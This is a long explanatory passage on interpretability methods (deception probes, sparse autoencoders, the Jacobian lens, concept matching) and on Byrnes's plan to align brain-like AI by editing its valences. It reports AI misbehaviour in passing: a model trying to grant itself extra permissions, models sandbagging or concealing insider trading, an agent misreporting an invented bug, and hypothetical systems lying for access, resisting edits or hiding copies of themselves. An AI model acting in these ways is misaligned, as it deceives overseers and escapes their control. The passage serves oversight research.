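### When the probe does the work itself

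Another criticism of probing is that a powerful enough probe might learn to recognise deception by itself, from raw details in the recordings, even if the system has no concept of deception.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

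selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising random labels. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, although even the linear one memorised many of the random labels.

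*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises this measure. It describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, because a language model's activity encodes which word it is reading, and the random label depends only on that word.

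A more serious limit of selectivity for value concepts is that a control task can show that a probe has found a concept, but only well-chosen examples can show which one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining AI systems, takes high selectivity as a sign that the system represents the property in question. But the detector of exposed deception would also have high selectivity. It would score 99% on the real labels and do badly on random ones, because the system does represent exposed deception.

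### The first-person problem

Even if the developers solve these problems and find exactly the pattern for deception, it will stand for deception by anyone, because their clips show Alice deceiving Bob. The developers want the system itself to avoid deceiving people. Byrnes calls the step from the general concept to the system's own behavior the *first-person problem*.

He writes that he would congratulate someone who told him their AI disliked being deceptive, but if they said it disliked people being deceptive, he would urge them to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone.

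Suppose a system could lie once to a security guard to gain access to a company's messages, then use them to prevent ten lies by employees. If the system loses a point for anyone's lie, it loses one point by lying to the guard and ten by staying honest, so it lies. If only its own lies count, it loses one point by lying and none by staying honest. On a larger scale, the surest way to prevent human deception is to control people or get rid of them.

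Byrnes considers whether first-person preferences are worth having. They encourage people to compete for credit and avoid blame, and a system that simply wanted a good future might seem more admirable. He still prefers them for early systems, because a system that minds causing harm much more than it minds harm in general will tend to do nothing when it is unsure. He doesn't think this preference gives the system an easy excuse to act through others, since a person who builds a bank-robbing robot can't convincingly claim that only the robot did wrong.

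He has several ideas for solving the problem, none of them worked out. Developers might find the system's pattern for itself and combine it with the pattern for deception. The self might be one of the easier concepts to find, because developers know which actions the system took and can compare them with the same actions by others. But the thought "this buyer is lying to me" also contains both the self and deception, so developers would have to find out how the system represents who is doing what to whom. AlphaZero offers little help here, because its designers built the distinction in by turning the board so that the player to move was always on the same side.

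Human social instincts may offer another route, since they seem to make this conversion regularly. For example, a teenager notices that all her friends are wearing green lipstick and soon wants to wear it herself. If researchers understood how this works, they might be able to build something similar. But the conversion seems to depend on whom the learner admires, so a system that watched an admired character lie might come to want to lie.

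The remaining option is to let the system act and label its own actions. Byrnes calls this "scary", partly because the actions may be dangerous. It also brings back the problem of the 1,000 clips, since overseers can mark an action as dishonest only if they notice the dishonesty. The system might then learn to dislike getting caught. Byrnes thinks it might end up disliking both dishonesty and getting caught, and that this might be good enough. That seems optimistic, because the labels don't reinforce a dislike of dishonesty in the cases overseers miss, which are the ones where it matters most.

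This is one reason he often uses human flourishing as his example of a target. Developers can look for flourishing in videos of other people, and they want the system to care about flourishing no matter who causes it. To find the pattern for "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, but they can't distinguish that from the system being helpful for its own hidden reasons.

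### Honesty probes in language models

With language models, researchers can easily get first-person examples by telling the model to lie. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a widely used version of this method in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same answer in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They trained a linear probe to identify from the model's activity which instruction the model had received. The probe then detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests.

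The usual metric for such probes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this approach on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They trained a separate probe on part of each collection and tested it on the rest, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A single generic probe, trained on the honest and deceptive instructions, scored from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. Its lowest score was on a collection in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned.

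The generic probe's mistakes suggest what it had learned. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model had instructions to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down problems. When asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes, the model told the truth, but the probe marked the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, the probe detects a real concept, but a different one from dishonesty.

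They also trained probes for particular kinds of deception, such as evasion or forgery. Choosing the best of these for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they chose after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples, the probe designed for a given kind of deception was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes that probes may generalise better if they target the character the model is playing.

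Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar gap in four sizes of a newer model, Gemma 3. Probes scored at least 0.998 on a standard set of lies about facts, but a probe trained on one kind of deception and tested on another could do far worse than chance, with scores as low as 0.147. A standard probe also did no better than chance when the largest model answered like a pirate or a poet. Probes trained on four styles averaged about 0.98 on four new ones, so more varied examples helped here as they had in CoinRun, at least for differences of style.

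Kumar also noticed that in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions to lie. The probes scored these just as highly as real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive that the model didn't act on, or merely the instruction to deceive.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits the simpler explanation. Three of its five probes scored 1.000 on examples like those in training, where only the instructions differed, not the answers. The best score was 0.992 on a new set of the same type and 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the answer itself was deceptive. But a probe in a larger model scored 0.964 on those scenarios, so some of the weakness may disappear as models grow.

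In the experiment that most closely matches the 1,000 clips, two concepts coincided completely. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a model for telling an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite number. With an ally, the true number and the number the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish "what is true" from "what I should answer". On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC as a truth detector was 0.006, meaning that its ranking was almost perfectly backwards.

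When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same recordings. Without that result, an overseer might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth from itself. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two concepts. The secret number was written in the model's instructions, and the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, the ally-only probe worked fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. When the examples are ambiguous, whether a probe finds the right concept is a matter of chance.

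All these experiments concern honesty, and most use statements that researchers can check against known facts. Labels for fairness would be harder to check because labellers disagree about what is fair. The experiments also used language models, and a brain-like system may store concepts in a form that linear probes detect less well. The difficulty with ambiguous examples would arise in any system because it comes from the labels.

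Continual learning adds a further complication, as another of Jayabahu's experiments illustrates. He gave one model 14 variations of its instructions without changing the model itself. When he trained a new ally-only probe for each variation, the scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's idea of truth. But a single probe that he trained once and reused scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Similarly, if a brain-like system's honesty assessor gave different answers after developers retrained it, they would not know whether the system's concept had changed or the assessor had settled on a different one.

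## Reading and matching concepts without labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to label, and it inherits any mistakes in the labels. This seriously limits an overseer who wants to discover what a system values without guessing in advance, so researchers have looked for methods that need no labels. Some break a system's activity into parts and then work out what each part stands for. Others would match the system's concepts to human ones by comparing how the concepts relate to each other, as someone could match two maps of a city even if one had no street names.

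### Why one unit rarely stands for one concept

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read than if each unit stood for one concept. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap.

Suppose a network with only two units has to represent three concepts. It could use these patterns, which point in directions 120° apart:

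- lie: (1, 0)
- joke: (−0.5, 0.87)
- promise: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so neither stands for a single concept. Someone who knows the patterns can still tell which concept is active, as long as only one is. If a joke and a promise are active together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), which is the reverse of the pattern for a lie. If all three are active, the patterns cancel out to (0, 0).

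Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. Large networks have much more room for it because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. A brain-like system built as one large predictive network would probably store its concepts this way too, but Monty does not, because it uses separate object models.

### Sparse autoencoders

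A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It turns the system's activity into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then has to reconstruct the activity from the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

*z* = *f*(*Eh* + *a*)

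*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α*R*(*z*), where

- *h* is the activity of the system's units, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction.
- *z* is the list of feature strengths, which is usually much longer than *h*. The function *f* keeps the strengths from going below zero.
- *E*, *a*, *D* and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts. Each column of *D* is the pattern for one feature.
- *R*(*z*) is a penalty for using many features, and α sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

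In the two-unit example, suppose the columns of *D* have become the patterns for lie, joke and promise. The activity (−1, 0) is no longer confusing. The autoencoder can't represent it as "minus one lie", since strengths can't be negative, and the exact reconstruction with the lowest sparsity penalty is one joke plus one promise. This step uses no labels. A person or a language model then looks at the situations in which each feature is active and describes the feature.

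Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and in the latter they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Sparse autoencoders have been less successful at detecting a chosen concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on two language models, using either the raw activity or the autoencoder's features, and used held-out examples to choose the best method for each task. The feature-based probes did best on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average score on the final test. They gave no consistent gain when examples were few, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. They also often did worse than a plain linear probe on unfamiliar examples, such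 as those in another language.

Developers who already have labelled clips of deception should therefore start with an ordinary probe. Autoencoders could still help an overseer who doesn't know what to label, but only if the features they find are the system's own concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) cast doubt on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one run with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two patterns were closely aligned. The two runs shared 42% of their features for a small model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested. In nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret.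 For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more hopeful results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature appeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features appeared in nearly all of them or almost none. Unstable features, which rarely reappeared, had less effect on the model's predictions and mostly responded to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable features more often captured broader meanings. The individual unstable features varied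 between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activity, with each run dividing that region differently.

If this holds for larger models, an autoencoder would have a fair chance of finding a feature for honesty in every run. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs as they increased the number of features, and a system with millions of concepts would need a great many features. A plausible description also isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible descriptions even from networks with random, untrained connections.

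Even an accurate description of a feature can mislead. When the model Claude Mythos Preview tried to give itself extra permissions on the computer it was running on, Anthropic's researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. An overseer going by the descriptions alone might have taken the features for signs of a bad motive.

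### Reading what a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own vocabulary to describe its activity. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, asks which words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer they compute

*J* = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*]

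Here *h* is the activity in that layer and *h*(final) is the activity in the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h* shifts the final activity. E is an average over positions in a thousand texts, which removes the effects of any particular context. Multiplying *J* by the current activity, and then by the table the model uses to turn final activity into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the few words with the highest scores are the reading.

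The readings often contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. It had chosen soccer, but when the researchers swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

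These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity. The researchers recorded the full pattern for a concept and split it into a part that a few lens patterns could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A probe trained on the full activity might therefore rely mainly on information that the model can't report.

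The lens has also picked up concepts close to human values. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" even when the model's visible behaviour looked ordinary. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted and asked to. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. A grader scored each report from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens. Removing the patterns for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the model without this training made no difference.

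An overseer would still miss a good deal. The basic lens can show only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary. Its output is an unstructured list, so "buyer", "seller" and "lie" might appear together without showing who is lying to whom, a distinction the first-person problem depends on. Some readings make no sense to people. The model can also use a concept that the lens doesn't show. When a sentence needed an adjective next, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when someone asked the model to name the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

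The method would be harder to use on a brain-like system. Language models act by producing words, so the patterns that drive their actions can be matched to words. For a system that acts by moving, the method would produce a list of movements instead. Gurnee and colleagues expect the equivalent patterns in such a system to depend less on language. If the system learned to talk, the lens might at least reveal the concepts it could talk about.

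### Matching concepts by their relations

The alternative is to use the relations between concepts. Suppose people rate how different four concepts are from each other: honesty, deception, conversation and trade. Researchers also find four unlabelled patterns in a system, P, Q, R and S, and measure the distances between them. They then look for a way to pair patterns with concepts so that the two sets of distances agree. Two ways fit perfectly:

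| Human concepts | Distance | If P is honesty and Q is deception | If Q is honesty and P is deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| honesty and deception | 6 | P to Q: 6 | Q to P: 6 |
| honesty and conversation | 3 | P to R: 3 | Q to R: 3 |
| deception and conversation | 3 | Q to R: 3 | P to R: 3 |
| honesty and trade | 5 | P to S: 5 | Q to S: 5 |
| deception and trade | 5 | Q to S: 5 | P to S: 5 |
| conversation and trade | 4 | R to S: 4 | R to S: 4 |

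The method has ruled out the other 22 pairings. R can't be honesty, for example, because nothing is 6 away from it. But here each of the other concepts is as far from honesty as from deception, so no calculation based on these distances can tell the two apart. A designer who picked one of the two remaining pairings at random and rewarded the "honesty" pattern would have a 50% chance of rewarding deception.

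A concept that is closer to one of them could break the tie. Suppose disguise is 4 away from deception and 7.2 from honesty. If the system also has a concept of disguise, only one pairing fits. But if the researchers also add openness, which is 4 away from honesty and 7.2 from deception, both pairings fit again. Moral concepts often come in opposite pairs, so a larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily help.

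The pairs in this example can only swap together, so a single reliable label, such as one recording of an obvious lie, would identify the concepts in all of them. Frequencies might also help. Most statements are sincere, so the pattern for honesty should be active more often than the pattern for deception. Pickett's network used this kind of information when it identified letters by how often one followed another.

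*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related criticism that claiming two systems represent things in the same way has no definite meaning until someone states which differences don't count. For example, if researchers compare only distances, they have already decided to ignore the difference between an arrangement and its mirror image. The paper adds that two systems can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others.

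Byrnes has suggested matching on a much larger scale. Researchers would take a human-readable world-model, such as the Cyc database, and look for parts of the AI system's world-model with the same internal structure. He expects even the best match to be fuzzy. One concept would often correspond to several, and some concepts in each model would have no match in the other. His main reason for any hope is that computers can learn to translate between languages without examples of translated sentences, which suggests to him that parts of two models with matching internal structures probably describe the same thing. He knows of nobody working on the idea. He also thinks there is no very good, openly available human-readable model to try it on, and has considered trying to make Cyc open.

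### Natural latents

Matching can work only if the two models have corresponding concepts. Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions, patterns that even very different learners have reason to notice, suggests that they do. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this idea into a theorem.

They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations equally well but may use different latent variables to do so. The theorem says when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable contains the information in hers. In their example, the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, and Alice's variable Λ is the temperature. It meets two conditions:

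- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the temperature, the details of one part give no further information about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out the temperature, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, which means that it accounts for everything the two parts of the gas have in common. Each part reveals the temperature, so Bob's variable must determine the temperature, even if he has never thought of it as a separate quantity. If his variable is also a natural latent, the temperature determines it in turn.

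They also prove that no weaker conditions on Alice's variable would give her this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ as his variable, because once *X*₁ is known, it gives no further information about *X*₂. The guarantee has to cover this case, so *X*₁ must be enough to work out Λ, and by the same argument so must *X*₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion, which matters because real examples are rarely exact.

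The theorem shows that some function leads from Bob's variable to Alice's, but it does not provide a way to find the concept. The function might be extremely complicated, and Bob may not have a single pattern for temperature that a probe could pick out. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and many collections of observations have no natural latent.

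Byrnes doubted that this kind of work could reach the concepts people care about, because he thought it started from objects in three-dimensional space. Honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and even daytime are hard to describe that way. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions don't have to be located anywhere in particular. For example, light readings from many places around a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the information they share.

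They also disagreed about concepts that people don't have yet. Wentworth compared these to snow for someone who grew up in a desert, which is unfamiliar but easy to grasp after seeing it. Byrnes replied with the case of people who exist only as computer simulations. A woman deciding whether she cares about them would try out analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice how she reacted. Byrnes argued that an AI system that could do this on her behalf would need something like her innate drives, and that building such a system would already solve much of the safety problem. Wentworth expected, without much confidence, that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human thinking, so a system could model it without otherwise thinking like a human, but nobody has tested this.

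### Evidence that learners converge

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns ideal reasoners. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* about actual networks. It holds that as AI models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

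However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why convergence is easy to overestimate. Many similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated networks, and these scores grow with the number of units. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that makes 900 comparisons, and at least one is likely to score high by chance.

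Their remedy is to shuffle the data. After both networks have processed the same items, the researchers randomly re-pair one network's items with the other's and recalculate the similarity. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect when there is no real correspondence. With this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement. It remained for measures based only on whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. These measures are less prone to chance agreement. If researchers list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,001 items, two unrelated networks will agree on only 1% of them on average.

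The networks agreed on which items are close together but not on how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses the same distinction. Researchers may therefore have to match concepts using lists of neighbours instead of distances like those in the table, which leaves them with less information.

Researchers still dispute how broadly models converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the best match among many layers can remove the global trend, so broader convergence remains possible. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design. On one global measure of similarity, untrained language models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found global measures unreliable, so the exact gap may not mean much, but training clearly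 isn't the only source of similarity. The same paper finds that models are more alike in how they process their input than in how they reason from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar patterns may reflect accidental correlations unless researchers can also show how each system uses them.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested matching without labels in practice. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model encodes a text. The paper describes a translator between the embeddings of different models, trained without any pairs showing how two models encode the same text. The translated embeddings were close to the ones the second model would have produced, and they kept enough information to reveal sensitive facts about the original documents. Large collections of text therefore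 seem to contain enough irregularities to prevent a complete mirror image. But a translation can be accurate on average and still reverse a few pairs. If a translation of 10,000 concepts swapped only honesty and deception, it would still be right for 99.98% of them.

These studies compared models that mostly learned from fixed collections of text or images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers systems that predict the results of actions, which are much closer to brain-like AI. It describes convergence in these systems as largely unexplored.

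### From objects to values

There is some reason to expect different systems to form similar value concepts too, since a concept of honest dealing helps any system that has to predict people. But the evidence is weaker for values than for objects. Language models may have similar concepts of honesty because they were trained on many of the same books and web pages, which already contain people's ways of dividing up the subject. A brain-like system that learned by watching people would lack this common source unless it also learned to read.

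Neighbour lists may be particularly unhelpful for values. People talk about honesty and deception in the same kinds of sentences, so each may well be among the other's nearest neighbours. Two systems could then have identical neighbour lists, and a matching procedure could still swap the two concepts.

Natural latents can also lead to the confusion between honesty and not being caught that arose with the labelled examples. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two long series of a salesman's dealings. If he lies often and people sometimes find out, an observer may be able to tell from either series that he is dishonest, so his general honesty would come close to meeting the redundancy condition. But a single lie that nobody discovers may leave evidence in only one place, such as a repair bill in a drawer, while his reputation is recorded in the minds of many customers. The theorem would therefore give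 a firmer guarantee for the concept of a good reputation than for honesty in one undetected case. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss this example, and a better choice of observations might avoid the problem.

People also learn their concepts, and they don't all end up with the same ones. Marti and colleagues found differences even in concepts of animals. A designer who wanted to match a human concept of fairness might therefore have to choose whose concept to use.

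### Would a brain-like system be easier to read?

Some people expect brain-like systems to be easier to read than language models, and Monty's explicit object models give this some support. A reader who debated this with Byrnes argued more generally that a brain-like design would have a world-model separate from the part that chooses actions, and probably more compact than a large language model. On this view, once people had deciphered the world-model, they could use it to simulate what the system was likely to do and discard any version whose plans led to harm.

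Byrnes replied that they would have to decipher something like ten million unlabelled entries and a billion connections, with a single plan consisting of a few thousand entries. He also guessed that a system working at human speed would consult and change this structure about five times a second. That is 18,000 changes an hour, which would take a person 300 hours to check at one minute per change.

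*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* calls the comparison with language models a red herring, because its four objections apply even if brain-like systems are easier to read: some entries may be impossible to describe, there are millions of them, they keep changing, and pausing to inspect them helps competitors. It is right that a system can be easier to read than a language model and still be too hard to read. But evidence from existing systems suggests that some of the objections are stronger than others.

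The first is weaker than it looks, because people can learn some concepts that nobody can put into words. In the 2023 AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts by comparing AlphaZero's preferred lines of play with worse ones. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried positions illustrating a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices, and did better on further positions of the same kind. Teaching by example might also convey part of a charismatic salesman's knack. However, someone learning a system's concept of fairness would have nothing like the much stronger engine that chess players can check their moves against. Four players are also too few to show how widely this would work.

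Language models can now describe features by the thousand, which helps with the number of entries, but the descriptions vary in quality. Paulo and Belrose tested how well each description predicted when its feature would be active. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. That may be good enough to list candidate features for honesty, which a person could then examine, but not to rule out a dangerous motive among ten million entries.

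An explicit structure would help most with the problem of change. If a system keeps its models separate, as Monty does, an inspector would only need to recheck the entries that had changed. In a network that stores concepts in superposition, a small adjustment can affect many of them at once. But nobody knows whether a system could represent promises and intentions as separately as Monty represents physical objects such as mugs.

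Inspection doesn't always require a pause. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it continuously with little extra computation and send suspicious readings to a person. This answers part of the objection about competition, as long as the overseer accepts that the lens will miss some concepts.

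## Making a located concept the system's goal

After developers find the pattern that stands for human flourishing in a brain-like system, they still have to make the system want human flourishing. Byrnes's plan is to edit the system so that this pattern has a very high valence, and he expects any future developer to think of the same plan. He describes the result as "mediocre" alignment because he hopes only for a future much better than the present, not for the best one possible.

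### From loving the moon to loving flourishing

Byrnes introduces the plan with the example of a person who hears from someone she admires enormously that the moon is wonderful. After this life-changing remark, she starts gazing at the moon and collecting moon-themed cards. She would volunteer for a trip there, and she would try to stop a villain who planned to blow it up. Nobody taught her these things one at a time; the concept "moon" gained a high valence, and so did most thoughts that contained it.

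As a simple model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average over its parts:

V(thought) = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *aₙvₙ*

Here *vᵢ* is the valence of concept *i*, and *aᵢ* is the concept's share of the thought, so the shares add to 1. Suppose the thought of hanging up a moon poster is 0.5 "moon", 0.3 "poster on the wall" and 0.2 "white circle on black". If those concepts have valences of 0, 1 and 0, the thought scores 0.3. If the valence of "moon" rises to 10, the thought scores 5.3, and she may now buy the poster instead of doing what she had planned.

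The case of the villain blowing up the moon needs a further rule, because the thought of it also contains the moon. Byrnes, who is unsure of the details, suggests that the brain represents this in two steps, first with the moon present and then with it absent, and that losing something with positive valence counts as bad.

For an AI system, the plan has four steps:

1. Developers train the system until it has a concept of human flourishing. If it has encountered a lot of human language, Byrnes expects it to have one, since it has to understand what people mean by those words.
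2. They find the pattern for the concept, for example with labelled video, and check it.
3. They edit the learned valences so that this pattern has an extremely high one. They might set all the others to zero.
4. The system goes on thinking as before, but it now prefers plans to the extent that they activate the concept.

In a variant, developers reward the system for each thought in proportion to how strongly the thought activates a flourishing detector. The system then learns the high valence by itself, without developers editing the valences directly.

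In either case, developers must make the edit after the system understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to resist the edit or hide copies of itself. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two stages. Developers could try to widen it by keeping the system isolated, or by letting it only watch and predict at first.

Setting every other valence to zero would also cause trouble, because a real planner can't work out every errand from first principles. A perfect planner could still recharge its battery, because it would think "I'll recharge, and that will eventually help people flourish", and the second half would make the whole thought appealing. Brains seem to solve this problem by passing some valence back from a goal to whatever helped achieve it, so that keeping a to-do list comes to feel worthwhile. Byrnes would therefore let the old valences fade gradually while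 useful habits acquired new ones.

But then many things have positive valence for the system, and nothing in its code marks flourishing as the real goal and the to-do list as a means. On reflection, the system might decide that it cares about the list itself. Byrnes replies that a means usually ends up with less valence than the goal it serves, so there is a decent chance the system would put flourishing first. He would also accept a system that didn't, as long as it still valued flourishing.

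Byrnes thinks the system would not make its goal easier to meet by editing itself to believe that "flourishing" just means hydrogen, which is plentiful. Editing itself would require a plan, and the system would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not arrange to believe that it is a paper circle on her ceiling. One reader pointed out that the same mechanism protects bad concepts. A man who says he values harmony may have learned only to value the absence of quarrels. If a friend tells him that an honest argument would do his family good, he judges the advice by the concept he has and rejects it. A system that started with a poor concept of flourishing could reject a better one for the same reason. This seems right, and it makes step 2 more important than Byrnes's answer suggests.

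### Doubts about the plan and the choice of target

Byrnes would propose this plan if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow and there was no time for anything better. He says he doesn't know how it would turn out, because a system with one overwhelming value would be unlike any person or animal he could compare it with. He is still more hopeful than some of his colleagues. He understands Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, to think there is at least about a 90% chance that developers won't get anywhere near the goal they intended.

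Human flourishing is also only Byrnes's working example of a target. The most obvious alternative is *corrigibility*, a willingness to help people and let them correct or switch off the system. He doesn't choose it here because the first-person problem makes the concept "I am being sincerely helpful" much harder to find than flourishing, and because he is slightly sceptical that a docile helper is the right thing to build. Some critics argue that a corrigible system would either reason its way out of its corrigibility or be too weak to be useful, but he mostly rejects this argument.

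Byrnes also considers *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. His own concept of this is linked mainly to philosophical blog posts, and he would have no idea whether a future described to him matched it. He expects a system that judges by matching to have the same trouble. A reader proposed the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes likes the sound of this but thinks it is a thought assembled from several concepts, and the plan needs a single concept that can be found and edited.

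This preference for familiar concepts has a drawback. People can recognise flourishing in ordinary scenes because they have seen so many, and the system would learn the concept from the same scenes. Those scenes don't determine what flourishing would mean in a very different world, which a powerful system could bring about.

### A society that matches too well

Suppose a system has learned a concept of flourishing from videos, and the concept consists of four features. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 on each feature, and its match to the concept is the weighted sum of those scores. The weights are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented.

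| Plan | Health (0.3) | Joy (0.3) | Friendship (0.2) | Resembles life in the videos (0.2) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| Cure diseases and end poverty | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.845 |
| Freeze society in a good year and prevent all further change | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.895 |
| Replace people with a simulated society | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.910 |

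Curing diseases would be a great improvement, but cured people live in new ways, and some make choices that leave them lonely or sad. The frozen society avoids this. Its simulated people look a little odd, but they are never ill or unhappy, so the simulation scores 0.065 higher than the best real improvement.

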